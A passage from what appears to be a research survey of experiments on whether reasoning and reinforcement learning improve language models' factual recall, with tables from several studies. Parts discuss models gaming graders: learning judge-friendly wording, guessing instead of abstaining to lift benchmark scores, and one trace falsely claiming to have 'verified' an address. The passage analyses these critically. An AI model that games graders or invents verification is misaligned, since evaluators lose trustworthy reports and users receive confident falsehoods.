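| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted) | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34% |
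| Gemma3-27B (prompted) | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21% |
| Gemma3-4B (prompted) | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 11% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. (The paper's introduction gives 25–33%, but the detailed results support the slightly higher range.) Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find stored facts. If it mostly helped the model work out or guess answers, it should also succeed fairly often on facts the model had not encoded.

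In both the encoding test and the experiment with supplied facts, the model sees related information before answering with reasoning off, and it produces facts that it doesn't produce when given only the question. This supports the idea that a reasoning trace works partly by recreating a helpful context. It also means that some facts may count as encoded because the passage helped the model infer them. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that would be hard to guess from the passage.

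The high encoding rates also apply only to facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their training text. A model may have stored far fewer of the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

### Where reasoning helps most

Reasoning helped most with the facts that were hardest for models to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Reasoning added 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones.

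The direction of the question had a similar effect. A direct question follows the order of the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question swaps the subject and the answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice versions, models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better, so the difficulty was in producing the answer rather than recognizing it.

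Reasoning could also raise scores by making answers more varied, which would make at least one of eight answers more likely to be correct. But more variety would not make a model right nearly every time. In most of the models trained to reason, reasoning increased the number of questions they answered correctly in almost all eight samples. It reduced that number in the three larger Gemma models, so the prompt to reason may mostly have made their answers more varied.

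### Answers gained and lost

The recovery figures include facts a model gains with reasoning but not those it loses. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both on TriviaQA for five sizes of the hybrid model Qwen3.

| Qwen3 model | Wrong without reasoning, right with it | Right without reasoning, wrong with it | Net gain (points) |
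|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 |
| 4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 |
| 14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 |
| 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 |

Reasoning corrected about two wrong answers for every correct answer it made wrong. One model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on it confused the island with British territories and named the United Kingdom. When reasoning made a correct answer wrong, the trace often contained phrases such as "but wait" and "I'm getting confused".

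Some of these changes are due to chance, because the models sampled their answers and two runs in the same mode would also disagree on some questions. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either mode, it would be right only with reasoning a quarter of the time and right only without reasoning a quarter of the time. Chance affects the gains and losses about equally, so the net gain is more reliable than either count. The net gain was smaller on other question sets. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 39.9% on Natural Questions, from 22.1% to 23.7% on PopQA and from 4.2% to 5.0% on SimpleQA.

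Reasoning can also change how often a model answers. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, switched reasoning on and off in six models. They told the models to answer only when sure, except for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined too often when given this instruction. The table gives their results on SimpleQA. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal reasoning setting, which produced no reasoning tokens.

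| Model | Correct, of all questions (off → on) | Questions answered (off → on) | Correct, of those answered (off → on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 45% → 56% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 97% → 63% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 42% → 71% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 61% → 72% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 81% → 33% | 5% → 10% |
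| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 53% → 37% | 8% → 9% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 answered more questions and was right much more often when it answered, which is good evidence of better recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nearly 10 points overall, but its accuracy on the questions it answered barely changed. It may have been able to produce some of the extra answers without reasoning but declined to. The two Qwen3 models answered fewer questions and did not give more correct answers.

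Once reasoning was on, making it longer did little to improve accuracy in most of the 14 models that Zhao and colleagues tested. For example, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. In gpt-oss-20b, longer reasoning raised the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions the model had declined to answer with shorter reasoning. Longer reasoning cannot add facts to the weights, so a model that has already recalled what it can may only become more confident in a guess.

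### What "off" means in a model trained to reason

Most of the models in these experiments had already learned to reason during training, and their developers may have given them less practice at answering directly. Weak direct answering could therefore account for part of the gap between the two modes. The single-filler condition cannot test this, because it still runs in the reasoning mode. In the four-score design, switching reasoning on and off in a finished reasoning model compares *C* with *D*, if the training being studied is the developer's own. The gap between *A* and *B*, before that training, could be quite different. The same limitation applies to the 15-point gain from reasoning that Ma and Hewitt found on TriviaQA with GPT-OSS-20B, which was also trained to reason.

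Calderon and colleagues' results for models prompted to reason give some idea of that earlier gap. Reasoning recovered 34% of the facts that GPT-4.1 had encoded but did not recall directly, and at most 21% of such facts in the Gemma models, compared with 40–65% in models trained to reason. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on training a model to reason, but the two groups of models also differ in size, training text and other post-training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

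A model may also keep reasoning when reasoning is switched off, which would make the measured benefit of reasoning too small. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. The paper recommends training on more examples without reasoning to separate the two modes. Models probably do less of this unintended reasoning when the answer is only a name or a date.

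## Reinforcement learning with reasoning switched on

Other experiments train a model while it reasons. In February 2026, Ma and Hewitt ran the main experiment of this kind on closed-book questions.

Reasoning models, which learn to reason mostly on mathematics and code, may not reason as well as they could about facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, even though the model already reasoned by default. The phrase did not help on the competition problems in MATH. The gains on factual questions were small, but they suggested that training might improve accuracy further.

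### A reward for the answer alone

Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with a method close to GRPO. The model wrote eight rollouts per question, each with a trace and an answer, and the reward for each rollout was

$$r=r_{\text{answer}}+0.1\,(f-1)$$

Here $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer exactly, 0.5 if it contains one along with other words, and 0 otherwise. The term *f* is 1 if the model puts its answer between the required tags and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted response loses 0.1. The reward does not depend on the content of the trace. Training ran for 1,240 updates of 32 questions each, with about 317,000 rollouts in total.

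The table gives accuracy with reasoning on. The middle column is the control in which Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned the untrained model on its own correct traces.

| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuned on correct traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (several facts per question) | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
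| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA (true or false) | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

All the gains from reinforcement learning are statistically significant except the one on SimpleQA. (By exact match, which also penalizes extra words, the TriviaQA gain is 27.1 points instead of 9.9.)

The table and the untrained model's 45.2% on TriviaQA with an empty reasoning section provide three of the four scores in the basic design. The trained model's score with reasoning off is missing. Ma and Hewitt report further tests of the trained model in their appendices, with the step-by-step phrase and on MATH, but the model reasons in all of them. They have released the trained weights, so another researcher could get the missing score by running one more test, without further training.

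The model trained only on TriviaQA, so its gains on the other four sets show that it learned something more general than the answers to its training questions. Those gains are much smaller than the gain on TriviaQA, and some of the difference may come from facts shared between TriviaQA's training and test questions. Yang and colleagues found that 4.5% of the test questions asked for a fact that also appeared among their 10,000 training questions. Ma and Hewitt used up to four times as many training questions and do not report filtering out such overlap. The 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions is therefore a safer estimate of how much the model's general recall improved.

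Fine-tuning on correct traces gained 3.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.8 on Natural Questions, compared with 9.9 and 4.2 for reinforcement learning. Practice with correct traces therefore explains only part of the gain. The main differences are that in reinforcement learning the model learns from new rollouts as it improves and is penalized for wrong answers. The fine-tuned control may also be weaker than it could have been, because Ma and Hewitt chose its final version by how well it predicted held-out text, and a model can improve on that measure without becoming more accurate. Both models reason, so comparing them shows which kind of training works better but not how much of the gain depends on reasoning.

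### Answers that come earlier

Training did not consistently improve the reasoning in the traces. Ma and Hewitt found that in many cases where only the trained model was right, it stated the answer earlier in its trace instead of reasoning more deeply. One question asks which writer's first works appeared in *Plain Tales from the Hills*. The untrained model considered Rabindranath Tagore, then answered "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

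Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have* argues, on a page about the work, that what looks like a confident guess may reflect a model correctly recognizing that it needs no further reasoning. It treats better calibration and better reasoning as points on a spectrum and does not try to separate them.

The Kipling example has at least two explanations, and they predict different values for the missing score. Training may have made "Kipling" more likely as an immediate answer. If that happened often, the trained model should score well above 45.2% with reasoning off. Alternatively, the untrained model could already have answered correctly without reasoning, but gone wrong when it reasoned. Training would then have prevented that error, and direct answers would hardly improve. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen3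 models lose 5% to 8% of TriviaQA questions that they got right without it, so the second explanation could account for much of a 10-point gain. A simple check would be to give the untrained model the questions that only the trained model got right, with the reasoning section left empty.

Other traces became longer. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydroelectric plant, the untrained model quickly answered South Africa. The trained model went through Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before it mentioned the Grijalva River in Chiapas and answered Mexico. This looks more like a memory search in which related facts lead to the answer.

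Traces for TriviaQA grew by 13% on average. They grew by 35% among correct answers, from 41 to 55 tokens, and by 30% among wrong answers, from 174 to 227. The figures for the two groups probably exaggerate the change, because training moved questions from one group to the other. For example, a question with a 100-token trace that moves from the wrong group to the correct group raises the average of both, even if its trace stays the same length. Such moves don't affect the overall average.

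### False statements in rewarded traces

In the trace about the dam, the model also named "the Chautla" as Mexico's largest hydroelectric plant and placed the dam on the Magdalena in Colombia. Both statements are false, but the final answer was correct. This trace comes from a test after training, but if a similar rollout occurred during training, the reward would reinforce its false statements along with the answer. Atmakuru and Goyal measured whether models memorize such statements.

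They trained six open models with GRPO and a reward for the answer, using questions from TriviaQA and QuALITY. For TriviaQA, they started from the developers' finished models. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about 265 books and articles. For this set, they started from models that had only been pre-trained, trained them further on the texts, fine-tuned them on worked explanations and then applied reinforcement learning. These models had to answer from memory, with only the title and author as context.

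For each training question, Atmakuru and Goyal picked one rollout with a correct answer and used GPT-4.1-mini to find a false statement in its trace. They skipped questions on which all the rollouts were right or all were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini checked the statements against the original text for QuALITY and against web pages for TriviaQA, then turned each false one into a question with four options. One option was the false statement, and the other three were plausible alternatives. The memorization score of a false statement *h* is

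$$m(h)=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)\;-\;a(M_p,h)$$

Here $M_1,\dots,M_T$ are copies of the model saved during training, and $M_p$ is the last copy saved before the model produced the statement. The value of $a(M_j,h)$ is 1 if copy $M_j$ picks the false statement and 0 if it picks something else. Suppose a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona. If $M_p$ does not pick Arizona but three of the six copies saved afterwards do, the score is 0.5. The table gives average scores in percentage points for statements from three kinds of rollout.

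| Model | TriviaQA: correct answer, rewarded | TriviaQA: question not in training | TriviaQA: wrong answer | QuALITY: correct answer, rewarded | QuALITY: question not in training | QuALITY: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.19 | −0.70 | −3.01 | 5.85 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.71 | −0.76 | −2.18 | 6.14 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.56 | 0.09 | −2.38 | 5.52 | 0.58 | −0.40 |
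| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.77 | −0.23 | −2.55 | 4.44 | 0.56 | −1.30 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 4.24 | 0.66 | −0.09 | 5.11 | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 5.58 | 0.14 | −1.69 | 6.88 | 0.55 | −0.86 |
| Average | 4.01 | −0.13 | −1.98 | 5.66 | 0.47 | −0.17 |

Over both sets, later copies of a model were 4.83 percentage points more likely than earlier copies to pick false statements that training had rewarded. The increase was 0.17 points for statements about questions outside the training set.

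A difference in timing weakens the comparison with untrained questions. For those questions, the "before" score comes from the same copy of the model that wrote the statement, but for training questions it comes from the last saved copy, which may be dozens of updates older. A model tends to write statements that it currently scores highly, so its scores for some of the training statements may have risen after the older copy was saved but before the reward acted on them.

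Statements from rollouts with wrong answers are a better control, since they also arose between saved copies. Training lowered the probability of those rollouts, and on average the models became slightly less likely to pick the false statements in them. The reward for the answer therefore seems to have caused the increase.

### Retractions, hard questions and abstention

Reasoning models often propose something and then retract it, which can correct an error on a mathematics problem. Atmakuru and Goyal compared retracted and unretracted false statements in the TriviaQA traces and found no evidence that retracting a false fact makes it harmless. The average scores were 3.8 points for retracted statements and 3.9 for unretracted ones, and the difference was not significant for any of the six models. In a manual check, their labels for the two kinds were right 87% and 91% of the time. Errors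 at that rate would shrink a real difference by about a fifth, which is too little to hide a large one.

Memorization was strongest on hard questions, for which few of the eight rollouts were correct. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that the GRPO advantage may explain this, because the only correct rollout in a group of eight gets seven times the advantage of each correct rollout in a group with one miss. But models also know less about the subjects of hard questions, so their beliefs about them may be easier to change. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced GRPO with PPO, which does not compare rollouts within a group, the average scores were almost the same. They do not report whether memorization was still strongest on hard questions, which would help decide between the two explanations.

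To study abstention, they replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above". After training had rewarded a false statement, models chose this option on 26% of TriviaQA questions, down from 32%, and on 19% of QuALITY questions, down from 27%, an average fall of 7.23 percentage points. The rate did not change consistently for questions outside the training set, and it rose for statements from rollouts with wrong answers.

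After a second pass through the training questions, models generally still picked the false statements they had memorized during the first. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 lowered the average QuALITY score by only 0.52 points, as expected from such a weak penalty.

These results rest on a multiple-choice probe, and a model that picks a false statement from a list may never produce it in an open answer, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge. They therefore also tracked the probability of each false statement given its question. That probability rose sharply after the update that rewarded the statement and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for questions outside the training set. This measure is closer to ordinary use, but it does not show how often a model would repeat the falsehood to a user.

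In a sample of 200 TriviaQA probes, only 39 included the true answer among the options. In the other 161, a model could only choose among falsehoods, so a higher score there shows that it preferred its own false statement to the alternatives, but not that it had given up a true belief. In the 39, models picked the true answer 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass, while their choice of the false statement rose from 8 to 14. The shift is in the same direction as the main result, but the counts are small.

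Accuracy on new questions still rose during the same training, by 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 on QuALITY, so a test that grades only final answers would not have detected the problem. The problem may be widespread, because GPT-4.1-mini labeled between 27% and 55% of the sentences in correct rollouts as containing a false statement, depending on the model and question set.

### Rewards that check the trace

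One possible remedy is to grade the trace as well as the answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, gave each sentence $z_j$ of the trace a score $s(z_j)$ of 1 if passages from Wikipedia supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 if they did neither. A small fact-checking model assigned the scores. The reward for a response with *N* sentences in its trace was

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s(z_j)$$

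where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a correct answer after four sentences, one of them supported, two contradicted and one neutral. The sentence scores average −0.25, so the reward is 0.75. A wrong answer after four supported sentences earns 1.0, so this reward can rank a wrong answer with a sound trace above a correct answer with a poor one.

Li and Ng also changed how training uses the reward. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Their version reverses the advantage's sign for contradicted sentences in rollouts with a positive advantage, so training makes those sentences less likely while still reinforcing the rest. It also reverses the sign for supported sentences in rollouts with a negative advantage, which makes those sentences more likely. This acts directly on the problem that Atmakuru and Goyal later measured,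 although neither study tested whether it prevents memorization.

Three models were trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that each require several facts. The table shows the results on three tests of truthfulness. One of them, HalluQA, is a Chinese question set. In another, HaluEval-QA, the model has to pick the correct one of two answers.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
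|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% |

The gains on HaluEval-QA are hard to interpret because all three models started below 50%, the score expected from random guessing between two answers. The models may have often failed to give a valid choice, or they may have tended to pick the false answer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to respond in the required form.

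Li and Ng also ran ordinary GRPO on the same questions, once with a reward for the answer alone and once with the combined reward but without the change to individual sentences. Their full method outperformed both versions on HaluEval-QA and a mathematics test. Its traces were similar in length to those of answer-only GRPO but had higher factuality scores. Checking the trace therefore seems to improve on rewarding the answer alone. But every trained version reasoned, so these comparisons don't show how the same training would affect direct answers.

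*KnowRL* (2025) describes a finer-grained reward, computed by splitting the trace into single facts and checking each against a knowledge base. Atmakuru and Goyal point out a difficulty with both methods. A trace that proposes a false fact and then retracts it is arguably correct as a whole, but the model still memorizes the false fact. Penalizing every false statement during training may also discourage a model from trying out possibilities, which can be part of how reasoning helps.

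### Rewards for long answers

With long answers, the main difficulty is to reward accuracy without teaching the model to say less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose DPO-trained model gave more accurate but less useful answers, also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward with three terms:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu W$$

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number that web search results support. The first term rewards precision. Adding 1 to its denominator avoids division by zero, but it also means a single correct claim earns 0.5, while ten correct claims out of ten earn 0.91. The second term rewards detail. The third rewards relevance, since *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. A response without the required reasoning and answer sections gets −1.

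The relevance term addresses a problem found in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. That answer would score well on precision and detail even though it contains almost nothing about him.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained one model for each of several combinations of terms. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

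| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

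The second combination has the highest precision but, by GPT-4o's judgment, the least useful answers, because the model padded them with true but less relevant statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded their main model for precision and relevance, but not detail. That model made 23% more supported claims than the original and about half as many unsupported ones, so it did not become more accurate just by saying less. They used different grading models in training and testing, which makes it less likely that the model learned to satisfy one grader, but they had no human checks.

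As with the DPO-trained model, the 23-point gain in precision reflects both training and reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on its own responses. This raised precision by 10.9 points to 55.9%, with fewer supported claims (17.5), and reinforcement learning then added 12.2 points. But the fine-tuning used the most accurate of ten responses to each prompt, so the 10.9-point gain cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

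Chen, Kulikov and colleagues created those responses by prompting the untrained model to reason, using two worked examples. They do not report the untrained model's score under that prompt, which would have helped to separate the effect of reasoning from that of training. They also did not train a version to answer directly.

Their reward also applies only to the answer, so false statements in the reasoning trace go unpenalized. In one sample trace about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained model gives the address and adds that it has "verified it before", although it had no way to look anything up. Its answer was still better than the original model's, which named a founder and gave the wrong founding date. The trained model gave 1736 and left the founder out.

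### Rewarding facts the model can already produce

Researchers at Baidu took a different approach to the same problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for stating facts that it could already produce before training. They prepared the reward in four steps:

1. The starting model answers each training question eight times.
2. Another model splits the answers into single claims.
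3. A verifier checks every claim against Wikipedia.
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist of about eleven facts for that question. The supported and refuted claims together train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true.

During reinforcement learning, the reward needs no search. If an answer states *c* facts from the checklist correctly, contradicts *x* and leaves out *m*, then

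$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{c}{c+x+m}\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{c}{c+x}$$

A third term, truthfulness, is the small model's average score over all the claims in the answer. The preferred weights were one quarter each for recall and precision and one half for truthfulness. For example, if an answer states six of eleven facts, contradicts one and has an average truthfulness score of 0.8, its recall is 0.55, its precision is 0.86 and the weighted total of the three terms is 0.75. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality.

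Training Qwen2.5-14B in this way to reason before answering raised its accuracy on biographies from 46.8% to 61.2%. The balance between accuracy and coverage depended on the weights given to the truthfulness and checklist terms. With the truthfulness term alone, accuracy reached 69.6%, but a coverage score on questions drawn from Wikipedia fell from 0.66 to 0.37. The checklist terms alone raised coverage slightly, to 0.68, but accuracy on biographies was only 48.8%. The preferred weights gave 61.2% accuracy and kept coverage at 0.68.

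Li and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which answers without reasoning first. Its accuracy on biographies rose from 61.1% to 65.0% and its coverage on the Wikipedia-based questions rose from 0.55 to 0.71, so the method works without a reasoning trace. Accuracy rose less than in the run with reasoning, but this does not show that reasoning made the method more effective, because the instruction-tuned model started 14 points higher and was trained with a reward that had no terms for format or general quality. A matched comparison would train the same starting model with and without reasoning, using the same factual reward.

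### Dividing the joint effect

The table places the main results in the four cells of the basic design. The tests and models differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and test | Untrained, reasoning off | Untrained, reasoning on | Trained, reasoning off | Trained, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hewitt, TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | – | 70.0% |
| Atmakuru and Goyal, TriviaQA, average of six models | – | 61.8% | – | 65.0% |
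| Li and Ng, TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 36.7% | – | 54.0% |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, long answers | 45.0% | – | – | 68.1% |
| Li and colleagues, biographies, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.1% | – | 65.0% | – |

If a model's scores with reasoning on are available from both before and after training, the difference between them shows how much training adds when the model reasons. This gain may come from both better reasoning traces and easier recall, and testing the trained model with reasoning off would help separate the two.

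Ying and colleagues ran that test on Qwen3-8B and found that accuracy on TriviaQA had risen far more when the model answered directly than when it reasoned first, though it may have begun to reason inside its direct answers. GPT-OSS-20B could behave differently.

Testing whether the model needed to reason during training also requires a copy trained to answer directly, as in the six-cell design. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes two training prompts that could serve as a template. One asks for reasoning before the answer, and the other forbids any "preamble, explanation, or reasoning".

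The experimenter would train the answer-only copy of GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, then test it with reasoning on. If it also scored about 70%, the 9.9-point gain would not require reasoning during training. If it stayed near 60%, the gain would depend on reasoning during training.

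## How much of the gain is answer form, grading or guessing

Training could raise a model's score on factual questions without improving its recall. The model may learn to word its answers so that the grader marks more of the correct ones as correct. It may also learn to guess where it used to decline to answer, and some of those guesses will be right. Either change could happen with reasoning on or off, so comparing the two modes rules out neither.

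### Exact match and a laxer measure

Ma and Hewitt graded each answer in two ways. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer after normalization. For the more lenient measure, GPT-5-mini picks out a single answer from the response, and software checks whether that answer contains a reference answer. "The author was Rudyard Kipling" fails exact match but passes the more lenient measure.

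| Test | Exact match | Laxer measure | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% | 23.6 → 6.4 points |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% | 24.7 → 16.7 points |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% | 18.0 → 10.6 points |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% | 1.7 → 0.8 points |

The gap is roughly the share of answers that were correct but worded differently from the reference. On TriviaQA it shrank by 17.2 points, which is 63% of the 27.1-point gain on exact match, so most of that gain is a change in wording. On the other three sets, the share is between 60% and 78%.

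The reward directly trained the model to use this wording, because an exact match received twice the reward of the same answer with extra words. Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned the control model on its own traces, keeping those whose answers were judged correct on content, regardless of wording. It gained 2.3 points on exact match and 3.7 on the more lenient measure.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. When Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the trained model's prompt, the model's exact-match score on Natural Questions fell by 3.1 points, but its score on the more lenient measure rose by 1.6.

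The 9.9-point gain on the laxer measure is a better estimate of improved recall on TriviaQA. Part of it may still come from wording, since the software compares strings and marks a correct name wrong if it is not among the reference answers. Training on TriviaQA could teach a model which names the reference answers tend to use.

### A judge and human raters

To check their language-model judge, Yang and colleagues had people label 200 outputs from Llama and Qwen on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For each model on each question set, 25 outputs came from before training and 25 from after. Five other models graded the same outputs.

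| Grader | Accepted before training (of 100) | Accepted after training (of 100) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (the study's judge) | 45 | 59 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | 9 |

By the study's own judge, training added 14 points, but by the human labels it added only 8. Yang and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves; it is a calculation from the counts in their table. The two figures differ because the judge wrongly rejected 11 correct answers before training and only 5 afterwards. (FactScore similarly overstated the gain on medical answers in the study by Tian and colleagues.)

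The sample is small, so if the outputs before and after training answer different questions, each gain has a standard error of about 7 points, and the human-graded gain of 8 points could be due to chance. The estimate would be more precise if both samples used the same questions, but Yang and colleagues say only that they sampled the outputs at random. The drop in wrongful rejections, from 11 to 5, has a standard error of about 4 points and could also be due to chance.

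The full benchmarks give a firmer figure for the gain measured by the judge, an average of 11.5 points over the same two models and two question sets. Subtracting the 6 points due to fewer wrongful rejections leaves 5.5, about half the gain. Given the error on those 6 points, grading could account for none of the gain, all of it, or anything in between. Regrading the full test sets would narrow this range. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash would be good graders for this, because each wrongly rejected almost the same number of answers at both stages.

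Yang and colleagues defend their judge by noting that, in the 200 outputs, it accepted no answer that people rejected. They add that its agreement with people rose from 89% to 95%, whereas it should have fallen if the models had learned to exploit the judge. This is good evidence that training did not produce many wrong answers that pass as correct. However, only 36 outputs after training were wrong, so a false-acceptance rate of up to about 8% could easily have gone unseen.

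However, neither observation concerns correct answers being marked wrong. Agreement rose entirely because these errors became rarer, as one would expect if training made answers easier to grade. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest that trained models give more definitive answers. Their grading instructions also count an answer as wrong if it repeats itself, so a model could score higher just by giving its answer once.

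The transfer of the gains to other question sets does not settle this either, because every set used the same prompt and judge.

### Training on exact match

When Yang and colleagues replaced the judge with exact match as the training reward, the gain on Natural Questions fell from 16.2 points to 2.0 for Llama, from 14.1 to 1.4 for OLMo, and from 12.7 to 3.7 for Qwen. The scores before training are the same as in the main experiment, so the judge presumably still graded the test.

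They attribute the small gains to sparse rewards, since more groups of rollouts contain no rewarded answer.

Exact match could also penalize correct answers. Suppose that three of five rollouts are correct but only one uses the reference wording. That one gets an advantage of +2, while the other two correct answers get −0.5, the same as the wrong ones, so training makes two correct answers less likely. More rollouts per question would reduce sparsity but would not fix this, so an experiment with larger groups could help distinguish the effect of sparsity from that of penalizing correct answers.

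The judge-trained models may also have done better partly because the same judge graded the test. Their answers would then fit the judge's grading tendencies better than the exact-match models' answers did.

If the whole gain came from learning short, standard wording, an exact-match reward should have taught that wording at least as well. The small gains with that reward are therefore evidence against wording as the full explanation, but only if the models trained with it learned the reference wording. Yang and colleagues do not report those models' exact-match scores, which would show whether they did. Ma and Hewitt's experiment suggests that string matching can work as a reward when it gives partial credit.

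### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a student's best guess has a probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average, so it is better than leaving a blank whenever *q* is above zero.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a Model A that never states a falsehood and declines when unsure, and a Model B that is the same except that it always guesses. Model B gets the higher score. Suppose both know the answers to 40 questions out of 100, and a tenth of B's guesses are right. B would then score 46% and give 54 wrong answers, while A would score 40% and give none. If training turned A into B, accuracy would rise by six percentage points with no change in what the model can recall.

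Such scoring is common. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

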